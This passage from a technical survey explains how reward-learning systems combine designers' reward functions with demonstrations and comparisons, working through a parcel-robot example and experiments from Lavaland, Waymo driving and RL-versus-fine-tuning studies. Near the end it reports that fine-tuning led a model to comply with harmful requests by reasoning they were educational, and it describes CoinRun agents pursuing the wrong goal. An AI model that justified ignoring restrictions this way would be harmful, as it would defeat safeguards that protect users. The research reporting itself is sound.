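The combinations above use the reward function and the demonstrations as separate influences on training. Another approach treats both as evidence about the true reward. The robot works out which reward functions could explain both what the designer wrote and what the demonstrator did, then looks for behaviour that does well under them. This matters most in new environments, where the robot has to allow for parts of the true reward that neither source has settled.

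### Reading a written reward in context

Designers choose a reward function with particular environments in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned this observation into a method called inverse reward design. It assumes that a designer is more likely to write a proxy the better that proxy works in the training environment:

P(proxy | R) is proportional to e^(β × J_train)

Here *R* is a candidate for the true reward, and *J*_train is the expected return under *R* of an agent that follows the proxy in the training environment. A larger β means a more reliable designer. The formula applies the Boltzmann model of a demonstrator to choosing a reward function instead of a route.

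Suppose the parcel robot's designer tests it in the training hall and can choose between two proxies, one that leads to route A and one that leads to route B. The designer chooses the second, −(minutes) − 5 × (people). With β = 1, the probability of that choice depends on the true penalty for passing close to people.

| True penalty for people | True return of A | True return of B | Probability of writing the proxy that leads to B |
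|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −4 | 27% |
| 3 | −5 | −4 | 73% |
| 5 | −7 | −4 | 95% |

The proxy is therefore evidence for a high penalty. It provides no evidence about glass, because neither route in the training hall crosses any. The proxy is equally probable whether the true penalty for glass is 0 or 20, but a robot that took it literally would set that penalty to 0. A proxy with a penalty of 3 instead of 5 would lead to the same route in the training hall, so it would carry the same information.

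The calculation takes a lot of computation in larger problems. To find the probability of one proxy, the robot must compare it with every other proxy the designer might have written and work out how an agent would behave under each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also tried a shortcut. The robot optimises the proxy in the training environment, records the average features of the resulting behaviour, and applies ordinary inverse reinforcement learning as if an expert had given β demonstrations with those features. On this reading, a written reward function amounts to a set of imaginary demonstrations from the training environment, and it leaves the same kinds of ambiguity as real demonstrations.

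"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in Lavaland, a set of grid maps on which a robot must reach a target. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. In the easier versions, the robot had a separate feature for lava, but the designer had no reason to give it a weight. In the harder versions, the robot had no lava feature. It received 50 numbers describing each cell, and the designer's proxy reward came from fitting those numbers to examples of dirt, grass and target. The robot sampled many reward functions that fitted the evidence and chose the path with the best worst-case reward across them.

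This robot entered lava less often than one that optimized the proxy as written, even in the harder versions. Lava produced readings unlike any in training, so the plausible reward functions assigned it different values, and the cautious robot avoided it. The task became much harder for every method when the designer's proxy relied on a classifier that labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that a robot that avoids unfamiliar things will avoid a pot of gold as readily as lava.

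Because each written reward is treated as an observation of the true reward, a designer can supply several. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has designers write a separate reward function for each environment and then infers one true reward from all of them. Designers found this easier than writing a single function that worked in every environment, and it led to better performance.

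### One formula for rewards and demonstrations

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extended this reasoning to almost anything a person does to guide a robot. They describe each such act as a choice *c* from a set of options, and use a function ψ to translate every option into robot behaviour. The probability of the choice is then

P(c | R) = e^(β × R(ψ(c))) / [ sum over all options c′ of e^(β × R(ψ(c′))) ]

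where *R*(ψ(*c*)) is the expected return of the behaviour that option *c* stands for. Only the options and the translation change from one kind of evidence to another.

| What the person does | The options | The behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates the task | Every run they could have demonstrated | The run itself |
| Writes a reward function | Every reward function they could have written | What an agent trained on it does in the training environment |
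| Compares two runs | The two runs | The run itself |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off, or doing nothing | Stopping there, or carrying on |

The options a person chose between are often implicit. Switching a robot off is informative only because the person could have let it continue. If the designer of the learning system lists the wrong options, the inference will be wrong too. For example, if a demonstrator took route B because route A was closed, a system that counts A as an option will wrongly infer that the demonstrator preferred B to A.

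Jeon and colleagues combine sources by multiplying their probabilities, with a separate β for each source. Suppose the parcel robot has both the proxy above and one demonstration of route B, also with β = 1. If penalties of 5 and 1 seemed equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of 5 are about 3.5 to 1 given the proxy alone and about 12.5 to 1 given both sources. The multiplication assumes that the sources are independent once the true reward is fixed. If the designer wrote the proxy after watching the demonstration, that assumption would be violated and the robot would count the same evidence twice.

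When β is very large, the person always picks the best option, so each choice adds the constraint that the chosen behaviour must have at least as high a return as every alternative. Jeon and colleagues used such constraints in a simulated case study of a robot arm that had to move efficiently while keeping suitable distances from a person and a table. They began with 1,371 possible sets of weights for these three features. A written reward function that worked in two training environments ruled out many of them, but some of the remaining sets sent the arm too close to the person or the table in two new environments. An improved version of one movement, followed by a comparison between two others, ruled out all the sets that led to the wrong behaviour in any of the four environments. Both pieces of feedback were consistent with a true reward that the researchers had fixed in advance, so the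 study shows how the constraints fit together but gives little evidence of how reliably people would supply them.

### Intersecting the feasible sets

Each constraint defines a feasible set of reward functions, and a robot with several sources can keep only the functions that belong to every set. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) builds a general method on this intersection. The paper lists demonstrations and comparisons as sources, but a written reward function also fits the method once someone expresses it as a constraint.

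Suppose the parcel robot's designer wrote −(minutes) for an empty hall where the routes differed only in length. The function establishes that shorter routes are better, other things being equal, and setting the penalty for a minute to 1 fixes the scale. It contains no information about people or glass. The demonstrator then took route B in the training hall, which implies that the penalty for people is at least 2. The demonstration could not have established the penalty for minutes, because someone who liked long routes would also have taken B. The intersection of the two feasible sets is therefore smaller than either one, but the penalty for glass could still be anything.

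Lazzati and Metelli point out that most methods now select an arbitrary reward function from the feasible set and treat it as the true one. A robot might select a penalty of 5 for people and 0 for glass. The penalty for people happens to be right, but in the later hall this function leads the robot across the glass, for a true return of −23. Following the written reward literally would have given −7. The extra evidence made the result 16 points worse because the robot discarded its uncertainty about glass when it settled on a single guess.

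Lazzati and Metelli propose choosing the behaviour whose worst possible loss is smallest. For a robot that has to plan, the loss is its regret, the difference between the best possible return and its own:

choose the policy π that minimises [ max over R in the feasible set of ( J*(R) − J(π, R) ) ]

*J*\*(*R*) is the highest return that any policy achieves under *R*. Lazzati and Metelli keep rewards within a fixed range, and the parcel robot's penalties need limits too, since an unlimited penalty would make the regret unlimited. Suppose the penalty for people is between 2 and 10 and the penalty for glass is between 0 and 20.

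| Route in the later hall | Largest regret | Penalties that cause it | Best route in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 19 | People 2, glass 20 | E |
| D | 3 | Glass 0 | C |
| E | 9 | People 10, glass 0 | C |

The robot chooses D, the best route under the true reward, without having learned whether glass matters. It would make the same choice whenever the highest possible penalties, *P* for people and *G* for glass, are both above 4, because the largest regrets are *G* − 1 for C, *P* − 1 for E and 3 for D.

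The rule protects only against the worst case, and it can make odd choices when policies may act at random. A robot that takes C on 5% of deliveries and D on the rest has a largest regret of 2.85, slightly below the 3 for always taking D. Applied to all policies, the rule would choose this mixture, which sends some parcels across the glass and has an average true return of −6.85. The rule weights the possibility that glass is harmless and the possibility that it is dangerous equally. A designer who thinks glass is more likely to be dangerous needs probabilities or narrower limits.

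Regret also avoids a problem with a simpler rule, which is to choose the route with the highest guaranteed reward. With the penalties above, the guaranteed rewards are −23 for C, −6 for D and −12 for E, so the rule correctly picks D. But a programmer could instead have given a bonus of 0 to 20 for a floor clear of glass. Under any particular reward function, this adds the same amount to every route and so changes no preference. The guaranteed rewards, however, become −3 for C, −6 for D and −12 for E, and the robot crosses the glass. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues encountered this problem in Lavaland and concluded that rewards need a reference point. Of the three they tried, the average features of behaviour in the training environment worked best. Regret uses the best alternative under the same reward function as its reference point, so the added amount cancels out.

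The largest regret of the chosen policy is what Lazzati and Metelli call the uninformativeness of the evidence for the task. The parcel robot's figure of 3 means that D is at most the equivalent of three minutes worse than the best route. If the figure were too high, the designer would know to collect more evidence before letting the robot work.

In a small experiment, Lazzati and Metelli estimated how strongly a simulated person preferred one way of driving along a road to another. The true difference in return was 0.39. A total of six demonstrations and comparisons narrowed it only to between −0.62 and 1.02. Their algorithm returned the midpoint, 0.2, and a maximum error of 0.82. An arbitrary reward function from the same feasible set could have been wrong by up to 1.64, and the usual procedure would not have revealed this. The algorithm handles only this kind of estimate, so choosing a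 whole policy by the minimax rule in a large environment would need a different algorithm.

### When the sources conflict

The intersection is reliable only if both constraints are. Suppose the designer had written −(minutes) for the training hall itself and had been satisfied to see the robot take A. Inverse reward design would then treat the function as evidence that A is at least as good as B, so the penalty for people would be at most 2. The demonstration implies that it is at least 2, which leaves only 2. Neither person's behaviour particularly suggests that value, and with a substantial penalty for glass, it would make the robot take E. If the upper bound had been slightly lower or the lower bound slightly higher, the intersection would have been empty.

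Multiplying probabilities has the same weakness, but it is harder to see. Suppose that one source puts the penalty for people at 1 and another puts it at 9, each with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.5. The product is a normal distribution centred on 5 with a standard deviation of about 0.35. The robot is now more confident in 5 than it would be in either source's value alone, although 5 is eight standard deviations from both. If both models of the evidence were right, the sources would almost never disagree this much, so the disagreement is strong evidence that one of the models is wrong. The product does not reflect this, because its width depends only on the errors assumed in advance and not on how far apart the sources are.

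Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, study what a robot should do when two sources of reward information conflict. In one example, an assistant books a flight for someone who asks for the shortest one but has usually chosen cheap ones. The request suggests a penalty of 1 per dollar and 9 per hour, while the past choices suggest 9 per dollar and 1 per hour.

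| Flight | Reward based on the request | Reward based on past choices | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | −82 | −18 | −100 |
| $2, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | −70 |
| $6, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | −80 |
| $9, 1 hour | −18 | −82 | −100 |

The request favours the $9 flight and the past choices favour the $1 flight. An assistant that adds the two reward functions books the $2 flight, which neither source ranks first. This is a defensible compromise, because if the assistant had to choose immediately and thought the two reward functions equally likely, the $2 flight would have the highest expected reward. Its maximum regret is also the lowest, at 29, compared with 38 for the $6 flight and 64 for each of the others. But the sum is a single reward function, so the assistant has no sign that anything is in doubt. A possible regret of 29 is a good reason to ask the traveller before booking, as Krasheninnikov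 and colleagues recommend.

They therefore want a method that turns two conflicting reward functions into a spread of plausible ones. They assume that the robot can learn more later and should meanwhile keep its options open, and they set four requirements for the spread:

1. It should include every reward function that takes each weight from one source or the other, in case each source has got different features wrong.
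2. It should include all the trade-offs between those of the two sources. For the flights, these make each of the four the best choice at some point.
3. If the two sources lead to the same behaviour, the reward functions in the spread should lead to it too. Otherwise the robot would learn nothing from the agreement.
4. Behaviour that follows the first source should be about as common in the spread as behaviour that follows the second, even if one source uses much larger numbers.

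### Multitask inverse reward design

Their algorithm, multitask inverse reward design (MIRD), mixes the behaviour that the two reward functions produce instead of mixing their weights. To generate one plausible reward function, it

1. draws a random fraction *b* between 0 and 1,
2. simulates a set of runs in which a share *b* comes from an agent that follows the first reward function and the rest from an agent that follows the second,
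3. applies inverse reinforcement learning to the whole set, as if one person had demonstrated all of it.

Repeating these steps with new values of *b* produces the spread. The form of inverse reinforcement learning they use finds a reward function whose noisily optimal policy has the same average features as the demonstrations. The features of each resulting policy are therefore *b* times those of the first agent plus (1 − *b*) times those of the second. Since the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, the true return mixes in the same way:

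J(π, R) = b × J(π₁, R) + (1 − b) × J(π₂, R)

This is never lower than the smaller of the two returns on the right, so whichever reward function the robot picks from the spread, it does at least as well as it would by following the worse of the two sources. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this the best possible bound of its kind. The bound holds without any assumption about which source is right or how either went wrong.

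The guarantee is weak when both sources share a fault. In the later hall, for example, one source could be the written reward for speed, which leads to E, and the other could be the unlucky guess with no penalty for glass, which leads to C. Every reward function in the spread then produces some mixture of E and C, with a true return between −7 and −23. None leads to D, because neither source does. The minimax rule found D by including reward functions that came from neither source.

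The inferred reward functions may also make little sense outside the environment that produced them. If MIRD mixes the $1 flight and the $9 flight equally, it must find a reward function that makes both more attractive than the two in between. With weights for dollars and hours, it can only do this by treating spending money and spending time as good. That reproduces the mixture for these four flights, but it would be a poor guide to booking the next trip. Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore recommend MIRD for acting in a known environment, and a variant called MIRD-IF (for "independent features") when it matters more that the spread includes the true reward. MIRD-IF simulates runs from every combination of the two sources' weights instead of only the two original reward functions.

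No method they examined meets all four requirements in full.

| Method | Each weight from either source | Trade-offs in between | Keeps behaviour the sources agree on | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the rewards | No | No | If they agree on every feature | No |
| Multiplying normal distributions | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| MIRD | No | No | Yes, feature by feature | Yes |
| MIRD-IF | Yes | Yes | Only if all combinations of weights agree | Yes |

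### Caution against usefulness

Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared the methods in a small simulated kitchen, where a robot can turn flour into pasta or dough, and then turn the dough into cake or avocado toast. None of these steps is reversible. The robot penalizes each action by the future return it would give up, averaged over the plausible reward functions. It can therefore begin a plan and stop just before a step that would rule out an outcome that might later turn out to be desired.

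In the simplest test, the sources agreed. A hand-written function rewarded cake, and a cake already on the counter suggested that someone in the house liked cake. The robot baked another one under every method except multiplying normal distributions. With the width the researchers had assumed, that method left a probability of about 22% that cake was undesirable, so the robot avoided baking. Multiplying normal distributions can therefore lead to too much caution when the sources agree, as well as overconfidence when they disagree widely.

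In another test, one source rewarded only toast and the other rewarded only cake, with a smaller reward for cake. The sensible course is to make dough, which both toast and cake need, and then wait. The robot that added the two rewards always made toast because its reward was larger. With MIRD and MIRD-IF, one source was least likely to override the other. Robots using these methods sometimes did nothing, because the inverse reinforcement learning step could assign a negative reward to dough when all the simulated runs happened to end in toast.

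In the most instructive test, one source gave 3 points for cake, the other gave 3 for toast, and both gave 1 for pasta. Neither source would lead the robot to make pasta, so MIRD rules pasta out and makes dough. MIRD-IF also allows for both 3s being mistakes, in which case pasta is the best dish, so it leaves the flour alone. This wastes time if the sources are right about what to avoid, but if each source is wrong about the dish it scored highest, MIRD has used up the flour needed for pasta. Both answers are defensible, and when Krasheninnikov and colleagues scored the test twice, once with each answer as the correct one, the results reversed.

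The designer therefore has to choose between the two methods by judging the sources on other grounds. Every assumption that makes the evidence more informative also makes the robot more vulnerable if the evidence is wrong. The experiments used a tiny kitchen, five runs per result, and a robot that knew exactly what every action would do. MIRD also runs inverse reinforcement learning once for each reward function in the spread, which could be too slow in a realistic environment.

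### Settling the rest by asking

If the robot can ask questions, it does not have to stay cautious. For the parcel robot, two questions are enough. The robot first describes the routes in the later hall and asks the designer whether C or D is better. If the designer prefers D, then −6 is at least −3 − *g*, so the penalty for glass is at least 3. D's largest regret falls from 3 to 2, and the remaining doubt is whether E is better. If the designer also prefers D to E, the penalty for people must be at least 4. D is then the best route under every reward function still in the feasible set, so its largest regret is 0. The robot can choose the best route in this hall without learning that the true penalties are 5 and 20. However, it could ask about glass only because glass was among its features.

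*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) introduced DemPref, which combines demonstrations with questions about which of two runs is better. The robot first uses the demonstrations and the Boltzmann model to assign a probability to each possible set of weights. It then repeatedly shows the person two possible runs, asks which is better and updates the probabilities. A demonstration is informative because the person chose it from a vast number of possible runs, whereas an answer to a question carries at most one bit of information. But the demonstration may be clumsy, and people can usually judge two runs more accurately than they can steer a robot.

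Palan and colleagues measured how many questions demonstrations saved in three simulated tasks. After one demonstration and 10 questions, their method estimated the weights as accurately as questions alone did after 30 in a driving task, 35 in a moon landing and 20 with a robot arm. More demonstrations did not always help. With the arm, three led to worse estimates than one, although still better than none. Demonstrations were harder to give in this task and so were of lower quality, and with additional poor ones the method assigned more probability to the wrong weights. Multiplying probabilities again caused the problem, because the model assumed the demonstrators were better than they were.

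One remedy is to keep the demonstration as a third option in each question. The person ranks all three runs, and the best one replaces the demonstration in the next question. This helped most when the demonstration was poor. In the moon landing task, 10 questions with this method achieved as much as about 20 without it.

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) also justifies the order of the two stages. It proves that starting with demonstrations yields at least as much information as starting with questions, under the Boltzmann model and with questions chosen for the information they provide. The demonstrations are the same whenever the person gives them, but the robot can choose better questions after seeing them. In Jeon and colleagues' grid worlds, where a robot could request either kind of evidence, demonstrations narrowed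 the possibilities fastest at first, and comparisons became more useful later.

Choosing good questions is harder than it may appear. The original version of DemPref looked for questions whose answers it could not predict. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with two identical runs is a perfect solution by that standard, although its answer reveals nothing. They instead choose the question with the largest value of

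(the robot's uncertainty about the answer) − (the person's own uncertainty about the answer)

A question comparing two identical runs scores 1 bit minus 1 bit, or 0. A question scores close to 1 bit if the robot cannot predict the answer but the person finds it easy to give. A robot using the formula therefore avoids asking, for example, whether a car should merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. If each question has a drawback, such as taking up the person's time, the robot should stop asking when no question provides enough information to outweigh it.

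Palan and colleagues tried the original method with 15 people and a real robot arm, which had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Each person trained the robot once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 questions. The robot then used what it had learned in a different layout. People judged that the robot did the task significantly better when trained with questions, and they preferred that method for future use. In many cases, the robot trained only on demonstrations did not try to reach the goal because it had learned to avoid the obstacle too strongly. This error had not mattered in the training layout, but the obstacle was closer to the arm in the new one.

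People did not find the method with questions any easier. The robot needed about 45 seconds to generate each question, or more than 11 minutes for all 15, and it could not prepare them in advance because each depended on the previous answers. One participant, quoted in the Stanford AI Lab's account of the study, said that giving five demonstrations had taken less time overall.

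## Whether combining makes behaviour more robust

A robust agent keeps doing what its designer wants when something goes wrong or changes. Robustness in this sense involves at least four different problems, and combining a reward function with demonstrations may solve one of them without helping with another.

| Problem | Example with the parcel robot | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar states in the same task | Someone pushes the robot off every route the demonstrator used | A reward function that also applies there |
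| An error in the reward function | The penalty for passing close to people is missing | Demonstrations that avoid people |
| An error in the demonstrations | The demonstrator takes route A in a hurry | A reward function that penalises route A |
| A new setting that neither source covers | There is glass on the floor | Nothing in either source |

Earlier results covered errors in the reward and in the demonstrations. Staying close to good demonstrations protected agents from faulty proxy rewards in several simulators, and VARL ended with about 1% cheating even though 10% of its demonstrations contained cheating. Most evidence on the other two problems comes from experiments that train agents under one set of conditions and test them under another.

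### Driving in difficult traffic

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, tested a mixed specification on more than 100,000 miles of driving that Waymo's vehicles had recorded in San Francisco. Driving systems have changed a great deal since then, but the study is still useful because it reports failures by the difficulty of the traffic. The policy maximises

expected return + λ × average of log π(a | s) over the recorded driving

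The second term is behaviour cloning, and its weight λ does not decrease during training. Both terms guide the policy in situations like those in the recordings, but elsewhere the policy depends mainly on the reward.

The reward function measures only the car's distance from other vehicles and from the road's edge. The car loses reward when it comes within a metre of either or leaves the road. Lu and colleagues relied on the demonstrations for lanes, traffic lights, comfort and making progress, which the reward function doesn't cover.

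They cut the driving into ten-second scenarios and trained a classifier to predict which ones would lead to a collision or near miss if one of Waymo's planning programs drove them again. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the car hit something or left the road, after training on the hardest 10%. The last column compares the distance the car covered with the human driver's.

| Method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | All | Distance covered |
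|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 2.71% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Adversarial imitation | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.20% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.33% | 4.11% | 3.66% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Cloning and reward | 2.59% | 2.01% | 1.76% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest 1%, the combination failed 38% less often than adversarial imitation, the better of the two imitation methods. Over all scenarios it had no advantage. Its failure rate there was slightly higher, by about as much as results varied between training runs. (The scenarios in the "All" column came from a separate sample of driving, so that figure can exceed the one for the harder half.)

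The combined policy also travelled less far in ten seconds, which gave it fewer chances to hit anything. This probably does not explain the whole difference, because Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress made the car go considerably further without causing many more failures.

In a sample of 40 failures by each system, adversarial imitation clipped objects 16 times and left the road 8 times, while the combination clipped objects 8 times and left the road twice. But 7 of the combination's failures came from straying into another lane or merging badly, and none of adversarial imitation's did. The reward reduced the kinds of failure it measured, but the demonstrations did not fully prevent the kinds it left out. In another 15 failures, a different vehicle hit the car. The other vehicles only replayed their recorded movements and could not brake, so some of those collisions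 might not happen on a real road.

Lu and colleagues argue that rewards matter most where demonstrations are scarce, but their figures only partly support this. When they trained on a tenth as many scenarios, using only the hardest 1%, failures on the hardest tests rose from 5.79% to 7.66% for cloning and from 2.59% to 3.61% for the combination. The failure rate for adversarial imitation barely changed, at 4.24%. That method uses no task reward but does practise in the simulator, so practice may account for some of the benefit that Lu and colleagues attribute to the reward.

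### Changed objects and disturbances

Difficult traffic can still be familiar. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) deliberately changed the conditions in a simulation where a robot arm had to pick up an object and put it on a plate. They fine-tuned one copy of OpenVLA, a pretrained vision-language-action model, on 16,000 demonstrations from a motion-planning program. Another copy received only 140 demonstrations and then practised, with a small reward for holding the right object and a larger one for placing it.

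Both copies trained with 16 objects, 16 tables and a range of positions. The table shows each copy's success rate in training conditions and in new ones, and the share of its original success rate that it lost.

| Test | Cloning | Reward after brief cloning | Loss, cloning | Loss, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 78% | 94% | – | – |
| New table | 72% | 84% | 8% | 10% |
| Strong visual noise | 51% | 67% | 35% | 29% |
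| New wording of the instruction | 67% | 89% | 14% | 5% |
| New objects | 45% | 71% | 42% | 24% |
| New starting pose of the arm | 34% | 80% | 57% | 15% |
| Object moves during the attempt | 29% | 75% | 63% | 21% |

The copy that practised was better to begin with, so the drops in success rate are more informative than the rates themselves. The drops were similar for both copies when only the appearance of the scene changed, but differed widely when the arm or the object was somewhere unexpected. This fits the earlier account of compounding errors. The planner's demonstrations followed tidy paths and contained no failed grasps, while practice took the arm through a much wider range of positions and included many mistakes to recover from. In one example, the cloned robot kept trying to grasp an unfamiliar object it was already holding.

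More demonstrations of the same kind would not have closed the gap. Liu and colleagues tried up to 64,000, and performance levelled off at about 16,000. DAgger might have closed it without a reward, because the same planner would have demonstrated how to correct the robot's own mistakes. The comparison does not include DAgger, so it cannot separate the effect of the reward from the effect of practice.

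It is also unclear whether the 140 demonstrations made the robot more robust. They roughly halved the practice it needed, but a copy trained without them eventually reached similar returns. All these results come from one simulated task.

### Changed rules

The best-known comparison for language models is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which used two tasks whose rules could be changed. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to answer with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". The prompt always stated the current rule. The study also changed what the model saw, training it on black suits and testing it on red ones, or training it on routes in New York and testing it in other cities.

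Chu and colleagues started with a checkpoint that had already received some supervised fine-tuning. They then trained copies of it with either more supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for each.

| Test | Starting model | More fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards as pictures, new values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
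| Navigation by text, new directions | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation by pictures, new directions | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Cards as pictures, new suit colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation by pictures, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The figures for new directions are shares of correct steps.

In Chu and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning improved every score, and further fine-tuning lowered every score. The winning method nevertheless combined demonstrations with a reward function, although the paper's title, "SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes", contrasts the two. Without initial fine-tuning in the text version of the card game, reinforcement learning failed because the base model's rambling answers could not be scored. Reinforcement learning also could not restore performance on one rule when it started from a checkpoint that had been fine-tuned for too long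 on the other.

The two methods had equal computation but not equal information, because the reinforcement learning set-up showed the model the checking program's response and let it try again. Training raised the score on new card values by 6.0 points with up to ten checks per problem, but by only 0.5 points with one check. Much of the benefit in this game therefore depended on the chance to revise.

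Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, traced the failure of fine-tuning to the prompts. They used the same card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The Sokoban training prompts always called the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", and the test prompts replaced these words with numbers or letters. Fine-tuned models scored close to zero. Lin and colleagues then changed the test so that the prompt still asked for numbers but the game accepted only the old words. The models succeeded almost as often as they had in training. They could still solve the puzzles, but they had learned to ignore the prompt's names for the moves because those names never varied in training.

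Lin and colleagues then gave the moves random names in each training example and stated the names in the prompt. This greatly improved performance with names the model had never seen. A search program had produced the correct moves, so better demonstrations led to the improvement without reinforcement learning.

On harder puzzles, with larger boards or hands of five cards, demonstrations matched or beat reinforcement learning only when they included written-out reasoning and the prompts were varied. But the reasoning came from a model trained by reinforcement learning on the same task, and Lin and colleagues kept only its correct solutions, so the reward had already shaped the demonstrations.

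Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that comparisons of reinforcement learning and fine-tuning usually give both methods the same questions but very different numbers of answers. In their own experiment on mathematics, reinforcement learning used eight attempts per question, and fine-tuning used one correct solution. They evened out these numbers in stages and measured performance on twelve tests outside mathematics. Reinforcement learning had raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning on about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as reinforcement learning had found, came close to 43.8. Adding about 98,000 wrong solutions, to match the total number of attempts, made the two methods about equal. Wrong solutions may help because many of their intermediate steps are sound.

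The best mixture of demonstrations did better than reinforcement learning, but 90% of the mixture came from the model trained by reinforcement learning. The comparison is a fair test of whether the training method itself matters, but a poor guide to what a designer could achieve without a reward, because training that model required one.

Some of the original gap may also have little to do with reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the model trained with rewards scored 45.7, and one fine-tuned on a stronger model's solutions scored 1.1. Guessing would score about 10, which suggests that the grading program could not read many of the fine-tuned model's answers. This test alone accounts for almost four points of the gap between the two models' averages over twelve tests.

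Short training can also make fine-tuning look worse than it is. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems. Performance in other subjects often fell at first, then recovered and passed its starting level as training continued. After eight passes through the data, the score on graduate-level science questions had risen from 44.1% to 63.3%. With small batches and the same number of training steps, eight passes over 2,500 solutions led to a score of 59.9%, compared with 46.8% for one pass over all 20,000.

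The same training also made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests, sometimes after reasoning that the answer would serve educational purposes. Ren and colleagues found a much smaller decline in safety when they removed the reasoning from the demonstrations. A model can therefore apply a useful way of reasoning to new subjects and also use it to justify ignoring a restriction.

Together, these studies do not support the slogan as a general rule. Cloning failed on new rules when its examples were few or never varied, or when training was too short. Reinforcement learning has the practical advantage of producing many varied attempts by default, but a designer can put similar variety into demonstrations.

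### Goals that training cannot tell apart

When two goals lead to the same behaviour in training, an agent may pursue the wrong one in a new setting while remaining competent. This is called goal misgeneralisation. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

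The reward function correctly rewarded only collecting the coin, but in every training level an agent seeking the coin would have earned the same reward as one seeking the right-hand end. Demonstrations from those levels would not have helped, because an expert who wanted the coin would also have run to the right-hand end every time. They would have given a cloned policy, a discriminator or a method that infers rewards no evidence to distinguish the two goals. More levels of the same kind would not provide that evidence, but a few with the coin in the middle could.

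Unlike the parcel robot's reward function, CoinRun's is still right in the new levels, so an agent that kept training there could correct itself. The parcel robot's reward function omits glass, so further training in the later hall would only make the robot better at crossing the hall.

In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) found a similar failure in robots that had learned from both sources. They studied π0.5, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence, after fine-tuning it on demonstrations of simulated household tasks. In those demonstrations, each instruction nearly always went with the same movement, so a robot could succeed either by finding the object the instruction named or by recalling the usual movement.

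To separate these possibilities, they swapped the objects and kept the instruction the same. Success fell from above 90% to between 9% and 47%, depending on the set of tasks. In 381 attempts under various changes, the robot performed a familiar movement from training 69% of the time and failed to move coherently only 4% of the time. It also used its camera. In all nine attempts where the researchers both swapped the objects and shifted them slightly, the robot adjusted its reach to the shifted position but went for the wrong object.

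Chen and colleagues then added reinforcement learning, rewarding success on the training instructions and scenes. The success rate during training rose from about 80% to 88%. The table shows success rates after objects swapped positions.

| Set of tasks | Cloning | Cloning, then reward | Cloning with extra layouts, then reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 55.4% | 55.4% | 69.4% |
| Objects | 23.8% | 22.4% | 68.6% |
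| Goals | 40.2% | 40.4% | 45.8% |
| Long tasks | 15.2% | 16.0% | 27.0% |

The reward made almost no difference, though it was accurate and the robot could try new movements. In the training scenes, the remembered movement earned the reward, so training did not discourage it. The extra layouts in the last column were mirrored or shifted versions of the original scenes, and the same instruction required a different movement in them. Each column reports a single training run of moderate length, so longer training might have had some effect.

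An experiment with a real robot arm compared two sets of 400 demonstrations. When all 400 used one layout, the arm succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts with objects in new positions. When they were spread over four layouts and the training method paired corresponding demonstrations, it succeeded in 35 of 40. The number of demonstrations in a single layout hardly mattered. In a slightly larger set of tests, the arm succeeded in 1 of 50 attempts after training on 100 demonstrations and in 3 of 50 after training on 400.

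### What the agent knew beforehand

When neither the reward function nor the demonstrations cover a situation, an agent can still use what it learned earlier. For example, a pretrained model might use what it already knows about glass. This helps only if training on the new task has not damaged that knowledge.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much of their earlier abilities models lose when trained on a new task by reinforcement learning or by supervised fine-tuning. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. They then tested each model on unrelated abilities it already had. Since training settings affect the outcome, they trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping earlier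 abilities. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task with little loss elsewhere. Models trained by supervised fine-tuning performed similarly on the new task but lost much more of their earlier abilities, especially when the new task was mathematics.

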